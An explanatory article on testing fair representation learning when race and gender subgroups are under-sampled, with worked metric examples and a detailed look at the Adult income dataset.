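# Fairness of learned representations when race and gender subgroups are under-sampled: tests on the Adult, Law School and COMPAS data

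## What is tested, and how

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to prepare data about people so that any model built on the data treats social groups alike. A trained model, called the encoder, turns each person's record into a representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Researchers test an encoder by building a simple classifier on its output and comparing how well the classifier works for different groups, such as Black women and white men. The comparison is hardest to interpret when the training data include few members of one of the groups. Much of the testing uses three public datasets: Adult (incomes from a 1994 US census survey), Law School (students and their bar examination results) and COMPAS (defendants in a Florida county, and whether police arrested them again).

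### An example, and the terms

Suppose a data company holds the records of 10,000 adults: 8,500 white men, 700 white women, 500 Black men and 300 Black women. It trains an encoder on these records and sells the resulting vectors to a lender, which never receives the records themselves. The lender is also told whether some of these people earn more than $50,000 a year, and it trains its own classifier on the vectors to predict this. If the classifier fails to identify high-earning Black women, the lender may have done nothing unusual, because the problem may come from the encoder, which was trained on 8,500 white men but only 300 Black women.

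A record might list an age of 38, 13 years of schooling and 45 hours of work a week. The encoder might turn it into the vector (0.8, −1.5), though real representations usually have more entries. In an experiment, researchers use a probe in place of the lender. The probe is a small classifier trained on the finished representation to predict the label. A probe with weights 2 and 1 gives this person a score of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−1.5) = 0.1, and if the cut-off is zero, it predicts a high income.

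Race and gender are the protected attributes here, meaning the traits used to compare how groups are treated. Each combination of race and gender defines a subgroup, so two races and two genders give four subgroups. The allocation is the share of the training data that comes from each subgroup, which in the example is 85%, 7%, 5% and 3%.

Suppose the lender now tries its classifier on 1,100 new people.

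| | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 1,000 | 100 |
| Actual high earners | 300 | 10 |
| High earners the probe finds | 240 | 5 |
| Low earners the probe wrongly flags | 70 | 9 |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 86% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the probe predicts to be positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it predicts to be positive. Accuracy is almost the same in both columns, yet the probe recognizes 50% of high-income Black women and 80% of high-income white men. The gap barely affects accuracy because most of the Black women in the test are low earners, whom the probe mostly classifies correctly. Fairness scores are differences between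 such rates. Here the true positive rates differ by 30 points, and the shares of each group that the probe predicts to be positive differ by 17 points (31% against 14%).

Unlike these rates, the AUC, or area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. If two high earners score 0.9 and 0.4, and three low earners score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the high earner has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

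### Why look for fairness in the representation

Deleting the race and gender columns does not solve the lender's problem, because other columns carry much of the same information. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, the correlation between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. The lender could constrain its own classifier instead, but fairness would then depend on the goodwill of the lender and every later buyer.

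*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) founded the field by applying the safeguard before a classifier is built. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, converts data about people into representations, and vendors can then use these to build any classifier they like. This division of labour came from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork, one of the paper's co-authors, and others. That work assumed that a measure of how similar any two people are was already available, and it had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues wanted to learn a mapping from the data that would remove all information about membership of the protected group and keep as much other information as possible.

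Their encoder works with K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the records. For a record x and prototypes v₁ to v_K, the probability of assigning the person to prototype k is

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where d is a distance, so nearer prototypes are likelier. The K probabilities are the representation. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y. The term L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the protected group's average probability and everyone else's. L_x is the squared error in rebuilding the original record from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the label.

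If L_z reaches zero, any classifier that is linear in these probabilities gives both groups the same average score. For example, if there are two prototypes and both groups have average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a classifier with weights of 0.9 and 0.2 gives each group an average score of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62.

On Adult, with 45,222 records and gender as the protected attribute, the largest difference between women and men on any prototype was 0.0027. The researchers also tested whether a second buyer could use the representations for a different prediction. They removed age from the records, trained the encoder to predict income, and then used the same representations to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the raw records, and the difference in positive predictions between the genders was more than 97% lower.

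Those figures are dated, and later tests have given less favourable results. Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning, software that searches through many kinds of model and their settings, to try to recover the protected attribute from the output of eight methods across six datasets. It recovered the attribute well above chance from the deterministic methods, including the 2013 one, at many or all settings. Methods with randomness or coarse rounding built into the encoder hid the attribute better when the fairness term had a high weight. The stated aim is also a problem. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that, when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, an encoder cannot both remove group information that an ordinary model would have used and keep everything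 useful for prediction.

The case for fair representations is narrower than it looked in 2013. An organisation that controls the final classifier can use other methods, which on tabular data are at least competitive and often easier to interpret. Cerrato and colleagues conclude that the only advantage unique to fair representations is that a trusted party can handle the protected attribute without the user ever receiving it. An experiment on fair representations should therefore keep the protected attribute from the user in the same way.

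### The steps of the test

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. It considers a data owner who is worried about two kinds of customer. An indifferent vendor wants accuracy and gives no thought to fairness, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate. The main test simulates the indifferent vendor.

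The test begins with a dataset that records both a label and the protected attributes. The researcher sets aside part of it as test data and does not under-sample that part, because rates computed from only a few members of a subgroup would be too unreliable to compare.

A careful test under-samples a group by changing its share of the training rows while holding the total number fixed. Simply deleting women would also shrink the training set, so the effect of having fewer women could not be separated from the effect of having less data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues used the fixed-total method in *Representation Matters* (2021). For Adult, they fixed the total at 10,771, the number of training rows available for the smaller gender group, and varied women's share from 0% to 100%. At a share of 10%, the model trains on about 1,077 women and 9,694 men. They repeated the draw ten times and scored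 every model on held-out rows. Their models were ordinary classifiers without a separate encoder, and they compared two groups at a time, leaving intersections such as race with gender to future work. The same procedure can be used with encoders and intersections, but Black women are scarce in most such data even before under-sampling.

The researcher then trains the encoder on the thinned data, with or without a term in the objective that rewards fairness, and freezes its parameters. Otherwise, training the probe would change the representation, and the final score would describe the representation and the probe together. Madras and colleagues discard everything else from this stage, including the classifier that helped train the encoder.

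The researcher then trains the probe, without a fairness constraint, on rows that were not used to train the encoder. If these rows also include few Black women, some of the final gap may arise in the probe, making a fair encoder look unfair. Finally, the researcher runs the probe on the test data and computes its accuracy and error rates for each subgroup. Because results vary between runs, researchers repeat the whole procedure. Madras and colleagues report the median of seven runs at each weight of the fairness term, and Cerrato and colleagues use 15 different splits of the data.

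Many studies also check for leakage, meaning information about race or gender that a classifier can still recover from the representation. They train another classifier on the frozen vectors to predict the protected attribute. The result can differ from that of the main test. On COMPAS, Cerrato and colleagues found an encoder whose predictions were fair but whose representations still revealed the protected attribute. They suggest that where the label and the attribute are correlated, a weak classifier will look fairly unbiased. In the extreme case, a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone has no gap between groups in positive predictions, true positive rate or false positive rate, so a fairness figure is nearly useless without an accuracy figure.

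### Three causes of the same gap

If the test shows a gap like the one in the table, at least three things could have caused or widened it, and they require different remedies.

One reason a model can be unfair to a group is that it had too few examples of that group. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) imagine a college entrance test that majority students take several times, with the help of tutors, reporting only their best score. Minority students take the test once, without tutors. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and a single model that minimises average error will fit what it means for the majority, because the majority has more examples.

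On Adult, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found that the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. Extrapolating the curve to unlimited data, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a subgroup's share of the training data is crucial for some subgroups and irrelevant for others, and proposes predicting which subgroups are affected from how separable they are in the model's internal representation.

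When base rates differ between groups, judging probes by equal rates of positive prediction can favor a less accurate one. In the invented test, a perfect probe would flag 30% of the white men and 10% of the Black women, a difference of 20 points. The flawed probe, which misses half of the high-earning Black women, scores better because its difference is only 17 points. Madras and colleagues accept that this criterion is of limited use when base rates differ, and turn to error rates as an alternative.

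Groups with different base rates can still have similar error rates, though. In Adult, Chen and colleagues found that 26% of men and 9% of women outside managerial jobs were high earners, yet their model missed similar shares of those high earners, 46% of the men and 54% of the women. Among managers and executives, it missed 16% of high-earning men and 41% of high-earning women. They guess that the recorded features explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, the remedy would be to collect more features rather than more examples.

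The worst case is a biased label. As Chouldechova and Roth point out, recidivism data record arrests rather than crimes, and police do not patrol all neighbourhoods equally. Suppose 200 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and police arrest 120 of them in one group and 60 in the other. The labels then show base rates of 12% and 6%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. A probe that reproduces these labels exactly has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and passes any test of equal error rates, but it identifies 60% of actual reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other. The test data have the same bias as the training data, so no score computed from them will reveal it, and collecting more rows of the same kind won't help.

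Thinning, or removing rows at random within a subgroup, can separate the first of these causes from the other two. It leaves the subgroup's base rate and label quality unchanged, apart from chance, so if a gap widens as the subgroup's share falls, scarcity is causing the widening. A gap that persists when the subgroup is plentiful needs another explanation. The informative comparison is therefore between allocations, with the method held constant, because a gap measured at only one allocation reveals little about its cause.

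### How a few tables became the standard

These tests need data that include protected attributes, and researchers have repeatedly used the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and catalogued 226 datasets, of which more than 100 appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and Law School in 17. German Credit came third overall, with 35, but it can't be used to study gender because its coding makes it impossible to recover the applicants' sex.

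The survey attributes the use of these datasets mostly to precedent. Early papers and ProPublica's influential 2016 investigation of COMPAS used them, which gave anyone with a new method an incentive to try it on the same datasets and entrenched them further. The leading datasets do have merits. They come from actual human processes, they record protected attributes, and their base rates differ between groups. Using them also signals that an author did not make up data to suit the algorithm.

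Papers published since the survey still use these datasets. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025), for example, reports results on Law School and COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues, however, question whether Adult and COMPAS are fit to serve as general benchmarks, because both are noisy and Adult is also old and has a contrived prediction task. They advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on these datasets. A better score on Adult is evidence that one method outperforms another on that dataset, but only weak evidence of how either would treat a loan applicant today.

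## Fairness criteria for four subgroups

Fairness tests on representations mostly report the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps. Each gap compares two groups, so with four subgroups researchers have to combine several comparisons into one score, which they do in different ways.

### Three gaps between two groups

Let Y be a person's true label, Ŷ the probe's prediction and A the person's group. The demographic parity gap between groups a and b is the difference in their rates of positive predictions:

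DP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, so it is a difference in true positive rates:

EOpp = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)|

The equalized odds gap adds the difference in false positive rates:

EOdds = EOpp + |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 0)|

Demographic parity requires every group to receive a benefit at the same rate, whatever the recorded labels are. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) defend a requirement of this kind, arguing that poverty, racism and similar disadvantages keep people below their potential, so a group's lower success rate in the data is poor evidence that it deserves less. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and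 admissions but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They point out that this can happen naturally when there is little training data for one group, as there is when a group is under-sampled.

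Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity. A perfect classifier always satisfies both, whereas the perfect probe in the lender's example would fail demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. It requires nothing for people who would default. Equalized odds also requires that people who would default have the same chance of being approved by mistake, so that both error rates are equal across groups. They also argue that these criteria shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better features and more data.

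The equal opportunity formula assumes that a positive prediction is good for the person. On COMPAS, a positive label means a new arrest, so the people most wronged by an error are those the probe flags who would not have been arrested again. The false positive rate therefore matters more than the true positive rate. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, so readers should check which rate the term refers to in a given paper.

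### Parity by race and by gender can hide a gap

The simplest way to handle two protected attributes is to compare men with women and then Black people with white people. This can miss unfairness to subgroups, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, half the population is blue and half green, half of each color are men, and the label is unrelated to either attribute. A classifier flags every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else. The false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people, so both comparisons show parity. But the rate is 100% for blue men and green women, and 0% for green men and blue women.

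The same researchers checked whether this happens on real data by training linear classifiers on four datasets, including Adult and Law School, while equalizing false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. The classifiers often treated subgroups unequally. The test was demanding because the researchers searched every subgroup that a linear rule on the protected attributes could pick out, many more than four.

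Lin, Gupta and Jagadish (2024) give a milder case from COMPAS in *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*. The false positive rate was 9% for men and 7% for women, so a check by gender showed little disparity, but the rate was 15% for African-American men. A check by race might have revealed part of this gap, but it would not have shown that the problem concerned men in particular. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) report in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that most fairness measures still consider one attribute at a time and that recent audits mostly ignore intersections.

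Checking the subgroups also covers the broader groups. If no two subgroups differ by more than 5 points, women and men cannot differ by more than 5 points either, because the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, and the same holds for men. This reasoning fails if researchers leave very small subgroups out of the check. Kim, Lee and colleagues leave them out because small samples give unreliable estimates for the wider population (*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, 2025). They therefore enforce parity for each single attribute as a separate goal.

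### Six pairs and one number

Four subgroups form six pairs. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compute each gap for all six pairs and take the mean. Their paper, *Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization*, is mainly about drug screening, but they also test their method on Adult, Law School and COMPAS.

Suppose a probe has true positive rates of 0.70 for white men, 0.60 for white women, 0.60 for Black men and 0.50 for Black women. In the same order, its false positive rates are 0.12, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04. The table shows the differences for each pair of subgroups and three ways to combine them.

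| Pair | True positive rate | False positive rate | Sum | Average | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, white women | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| White men, Black men | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| White men, Black women | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| White women, Black men | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| White women, Black women | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
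| Black men, Black women | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| **Mean of the six pairs** | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.103 |
| **Maximum** | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Under the definition used here and by Wang and colleagues, which sums the two differences, the mean equalized odds gap is 0.143 and the maximum is 0.28. For the same probe, averaging the two differences would give a mean of 0.072 and a maximum of 0.14, and taking the larger difference would give 0.103 and 0.20. The highest of these six figures is almost four times the lowest, although all of them describe the same predictions. Readers therefore can't compare equalized odds figures from different papers without knowing how each paper combines the two differences and whether it reports the mean or the maximum.

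Within one paper, the choice between the mean and the maximum gap makes a limited difference. For a single rate and four subgroups, the mean gap is always between one half and two thirds of the maximum. If the highest and lowest rates differ by R and the two middle rates differ by d, the six pairwise differences add up to 3R + d, because each middle subgroup's differences from the highest and the lowest add up to R. The mean gap is therefore R/2 + d/6, where d is between 0 and R. This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues found similar results when they used the maximum instead of the mean.

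Different sets of rates can have the same mean and maximum gap. If the probe had a true positive rate of 0.70 for three subgroups and 0.50 for Black women, the mean gap would be 0.10 and the maximum 0.20, the same as in the table, where the rates are more spread out. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) proposes also reporting the variance of the pairwise differences, which is three times as large when only Black women have the low rate as it is for the rates in the table. With only four subgroups, though, a paper can print all four rates, which is more informative than any summary of them.

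Some summaries are not based on comparing pairs of subgroups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists several, including the largest and the mean distance from the average of the groups. The average true positive rate in the example is 0.60, so these distances are 0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the highest rate minus the lowest. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses the largest distance from the average as its general definition of a fairness gap. Most such summaries also tend to be too high when a subgroup is small, because chance alone makes measured rates differ.

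### Weighting by size, and comparing ratios

All the scores so far count a subgroup equally whether it contains 3% of the population or 85%. Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each subgroup's gap by its size. For demographic parity, a classifier satisfies their criterion at level γ if, for every subgroup g,

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ.

For false positive rates, the weight is the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative label. Researchers weight the gap so that they can estimate it reliably even for a small subgroup, where any error in the measured rate is multiplied by a small weight.

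Foulds and colleagues object that the weighting discounts the minorities that the criterion should protect. They imagine a classifier that gives positive predictions to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Although these rates stay the same, γ is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, 0.063 if it is a tenth and 0.007 if it is a hundredth. A researcher who under-sampled the minority in the test data as well as the training data would therefore see the score improve simply because the minority's share of the test data was smaller.

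*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a criterion by Molina and Loiseau that has a similar weakness. It accepts a classifier if the expected share of people who face discrimination above some level ε is below δ. If δ is 5%, a classifier could pass while discriminating without limit against a subgroup that makes up 3% of the population.

Foulds and colleagues propose comparing ratios. They start from the 80% rule, a guideline in US employment law under which there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate of favorable outcomes is less than 0.8 times another's. Their criterion requires, for every pair of subgroups s and t and for each outcome y,

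e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε.

Perfect parity gives ε = 0, and the 80% rule corresponds to ε = 0.223. For the classifier with rates of 80% and 10%, ε is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08, however small the minority is. The ε for the subgroups is provably an upper limit on ε for race or gender alone. In an invented admissions dataset, ε is 1.51 for the four subgroups, 0.87 by race and 0.23 by gender.

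*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the ratio criterion to true and false positive rates. For the probe in the table, the highest true positive rate is 1.4 times the lowest (ε = 0.34), and the highest false positive rate is three times the lowest (ε = 1.10). Equalized odds requires both conditions, so the overall ε is the larger value, 1.10, which comes from the false positive rates. If differences are added instead, true positive rates contribute 0.20 of the maximum gap of 0.28. Switching from differences to ratios therefore changes which error appears to be the main problem, because a small difference between low rates can produce a large ratio.

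The choice between a ratio and a size-weighted gap also affects training. In an older experiment on Adult, Foulds and colleagues found ε = 1.65 for an ordinary classifier, which means one subgroup was about five times as likely as another to receive some outcome. A penalty on the ratio reduced ε to 0.43 and lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. A penalty on the size-weighted gap left ε at 1.33, with an accuracy of 83.5%. These values of ε are based on predicted probabilities. With yes-or-no predictions, the ratio penalty reduced ε only from 2.12 to 1.60, so its advantage was smaller.

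Ratios of rates are unstable for small subgroups, because a single prediction can change a low rate severalfold. Foulds and colleagues allow a constant to be added to the counts to stabilize the estimate. Němeček and colleagues object that this constant determines the result when there are many protected attributes. The risk is smaller with four subgroups, but it remains if one of them has only a few dozen members.

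### Parity by making people worse off

A gap can close because the worst-served subgroup does better or because the others do worse. The second case is called levelling down, and none of the gap measures is enough to tell which has happened.

Suppose the lender uses the probe in the table but randomly rejects two in seven of the white men it would have approved, one in six of the white women and one in six of the Black men. All four true positive rates are then 0.50, so the equal opportunity gap is zero, and the mean equalized odds gap falls from 0.143 to 0.026, but no Black woman is more likely to get a loan than before. An encoder could have the same effect less visibly by adding noise to the representations of the better-served subgroups.

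A classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gaps between groups, so Hardt and colleagues look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy equalized odds. This rules out useless solutions but not all levelling down. Their method adjusts the output of an existing classifier, and equalized odds requires the same two error rates in every group, so every group is limited to rates that are achievable for the group the classifier predicts worst. They argue that this gives the decision maker a reason to improve predictions for that group. This argument is weaker for a lender that buys finished representations and cannot collect new features for the encoder.

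Worst-group AUC, the lowest AUC in any subgroup, is a useful safeguard because it rises only if the worst-served subgroup gains. If the AUC is 0.90 for white men, 0.86 for white women, 0.85 for Black men and 0.80 for Black women, one method might lower everyone to 0.80 and another might raise the four figures to 0.93, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.83. The first method removes the gap between best and worst, while the second leaves it at 0.10 but has the higher worst-group AUC, 0.83 against 0.80. Preferring the second method on this basis assumes that the position of the worst-off matters more than equality as such. Němeček and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice for a similar focus on the most disadvantaged groups.

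However, AUC only compares people within a subgroup. Suppose all high-earning white men score 0.9 and the other white men 0.3, while all high-earning Black women score 0.4 and the other Black women 0.1. The ranking is perfect in both subgroups, so both have an AUC of 1. But a lender with a single cut-off of 0.5 would approve every high-earning white man and no high-earning Black woman. Worst-group AUC is therefore best read together with the true positive rates, which in this example are 1 for white men and 0 for Black women.

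### Calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A lender may also want a score to be calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to have the positive outcome, whichever group they belong to. A related criterion, predictive parity, requires the positive predictive value to be equal across groups, where this value is the share of people flagged by the classifier who are true positives. Calibration implies predictive parity for a score with only two values, but may not for a score with more.

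Chouldechova showed that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or unachievable in practice, such as a classifier that makes no false positives.

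Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 60% and a positive predictive value of 75% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 200 |
| Positives the classifier finds | 300 | 120 |
| People it flags in total | 400 | 160 |
| Negatives it wrongly flags | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

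A flag is correct 75% of the time in both groups, but a person with a negative label is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. To equalize the false positive rates at 20%, the classifier would have to flag 160 people with negative labels in the second group. Only 120 of the 280 people flagged there would then be true positives, so a flag would be correct 43% of the time in the second group and 75% in the first.

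*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with many values. A calibrated score generally cannot also have the same average in both groups both for actual positives and for actual negatives. The public dispute over whether the COMPAS score was racially biased centered on this conflict.

Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If judges add 12 months to the sentence of everyone flagged as high risk, the average sentences of people who would not have reoffended differ between the groups by 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. In the example, the rates differ by 0.15, so the average sentences differ by 1.8 months.

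If any two of the four subgroups have different base rates, a probe with an equalized odds gap of zero will generally have unequal predictive values for them, and none of the three gaps measures this difference. If the vectors are meant for lenders who will read a score as a probability, a test also needs to report calibration for each subgroup.

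## The Adult income data

Adult contains records of 48,842 people who answered a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994, and the task is to predict whether each person's income exceeded $50,000. Barry Becker extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the public UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996, without fairness in mind. A copy of the original notes, the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, lists error rates from 14% to 21% for 16 general-purpose algorithms and describes the data as a "hard domain with a nice number of records". Fairness researchers began using Adult around 2009, and the 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues made it popular.

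### The survey and the filters

The notes gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) identified it in *Retiring Adult* by searching survey files for variables whose values matched Adult's row by row. Adult's rows came from the Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Thirteen of Adult's 15 columns matched exactly, and native country matched almost exactly. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike Adult, gives each person's income in dollars.

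According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker kept only people who were older than 16, worked some hours each week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. The dataset therefore covers only working people.

The filters may also have removed many married women. Men make up 67% of the rows, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) counts 19,716 husbands but only 2,331 wives, which is hard to explain by employment alone. The income filter may be one cause, because it used adjusted gross income, and a couple who file taxes jointly have one figure between them. If the survey files recorded that figure under the husband, the filter would have dropped the wife. According to the documentation of a sister dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), Adult's label also came from adjusted gross income, not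 total personal income. Some labels may therefore describe a couple's joint income, although Ding and colleagues treat the label as individual income.

Besides the label, Adult has 14 columns: age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country and a survey weight called fnlwgt. The Census Bureau sets such weights so that the sample matches independent population estimates, according to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*. Researchers often discard the weight because it is not a trait of the person. Percentages computed without it describe the sample and may differ from those for the country.

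The usual split is random, with 32,561 rows for training and 16,281 for testing. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) found missing values in 3,620 rows, all but a few of them in the columns for employer, occupation and native country. Many researchers delete these rows, which leaves 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. Deleting them slightly changes the population. The published totals imply that about 13% of the deleted people were high earners, compared with 25% of those who remain.

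The remaining values contain errors too. Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and that the Census Bureau capped recorded capital gains at $99,999 to protect privacy.

### The four subgroups

*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for every combination of race, gender and income. The table uses these counts, which cover the 45,222 complete rows in the training and test data combined.

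| Subgroup | People | Share of the data | High earners | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 27,020 | 59.7% | 8,752 | 32.4% |
| White women | 11,883 | 26.3% | 1,455 | 12.2% |
| Black men | 2,144 | 4.7% | 408 | 19.0% |
| Black women | 2,084 | 4.6% | 126 | 6.0% |
| Everyone else | 2,091 | 4.6% | 467 | 22.3% |

In the Adult data, White men outnumber Black women 13 to 1 and are five times as likely to have a positive label, meaning a high income. If the usual split divides Black women in proportion, the test file holds about 695 of them, of whom about 42 are high earners. The true positive rate for Black women is calculated from those 42 people, so each one changes it by 2.4 percentage points. The training file would hold about 84 high-earning Black women, so halving the number of Black women in it would leave an encoder with about 42 positive examples from this group.

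Many papers instead form four subgroups by merging everyone who is not white. This gives 3,507 non-white men with a base rate of 22.4% and 2,812 non-white women with a base rate of 7.6%. The merged groups are larger, but they combine racial groups with very different base rates. Asian and Pacific Islander men have a base rate of 35.1%, higher than that of white men, so a method could improve the average for non-white men without helping Black men.

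### How other columns reveal gender

Even if a researcher deletes the sex column, the relationship column still labels some people "Husband" or "Wife". These two values cover 45% of the rows, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* found that they match the recorded sex almost without exception. Marital status indicates sex less directly, but 89% of people married to a civilian spouse who lives with them are men.

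A rule that guesses "man" for every husband and "woman" for everyone else would be right about 74% of the time, while guessing "man" for everyone would be right 67% of the time. A linear model in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) did better, predicting sex with 84% accuracy from the other columns and the income label. It predicted race with 90% accuracy, but guessing "white" every time would do as well, because about 90% of the Black and white people in Adult are white. Adult's other columns can clearly be used to predict gender, but this result is not evidence that they can be used to predict race.

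Average measures can understate how much a single value reveals. In Adult, a person listed as a wife is almost certainly female, but being a wife predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.57, barely better than guessing, because just 14% of the women are wives.

Deleting the relationship column as well would not solve the problem. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) reports a similar test with marital status. A model trained without marital status used relationship as a substitute. After retraining without relationship too, the model contained another fairly strong substitute, a combination of age, sex and capital losses. Gender also has other substitutes. Le Quy and colleagues found, for example, that about seven times as many men as women in Adult work more than 40 hours a week.

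One column in Adult records husbands and wives separately, so an encoder that hides gender must blur the difference between husbands and other people. Married people in these data tend to have higher incomes, so the blurring is likely to reduce accuracy. Part of the accuracy loss that papers report on Adult may come from this column, and the loss could be smaller on data that do not record husbands and wives separately.

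### What the $50,000 threshold does

The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so the $50,000 threshold was high. Ding and colleagues place it at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

Ordinary accuracy figures on Adult are misleading because most people in the data, especially women, earn less than the threshold. *FairTest* (2015) reports that 89% of the women and 70% of the men do. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression that was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. The higher figures for women and Black people don't show that the model served them best. A classifier that predicted low income for everyone would be right for 89% of women, and the regression improves on this by less than four points.

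Ding and colleagues' reconstruction includes incomes in dollars, so they could vary the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value, they trained boosted decision trees and measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. All three measures changed substantially with the threshold.

They then applied three remedies for unfairness: the 2013 encoder by Zemel and colleagues, a method that adds a fairness constraint during training, and the output adjustment by Hardt and colleagues. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so the standard version of Adult makes the loss of accuracy look small. When the constrained method enforced demographic parity, its equal opportunity gap also grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had positive labels that the researchers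 could not meaningfully compare the methods on equal opportunity.

A ranking of methods at $50,000 may therefore not hold at $25,000. The experiment is not entirely even-handed, though, because the researchers chose the encoder's settings at $50,000. Some of the encoder's change in performance at other thresholds may reflect settings that no longer suited the task.

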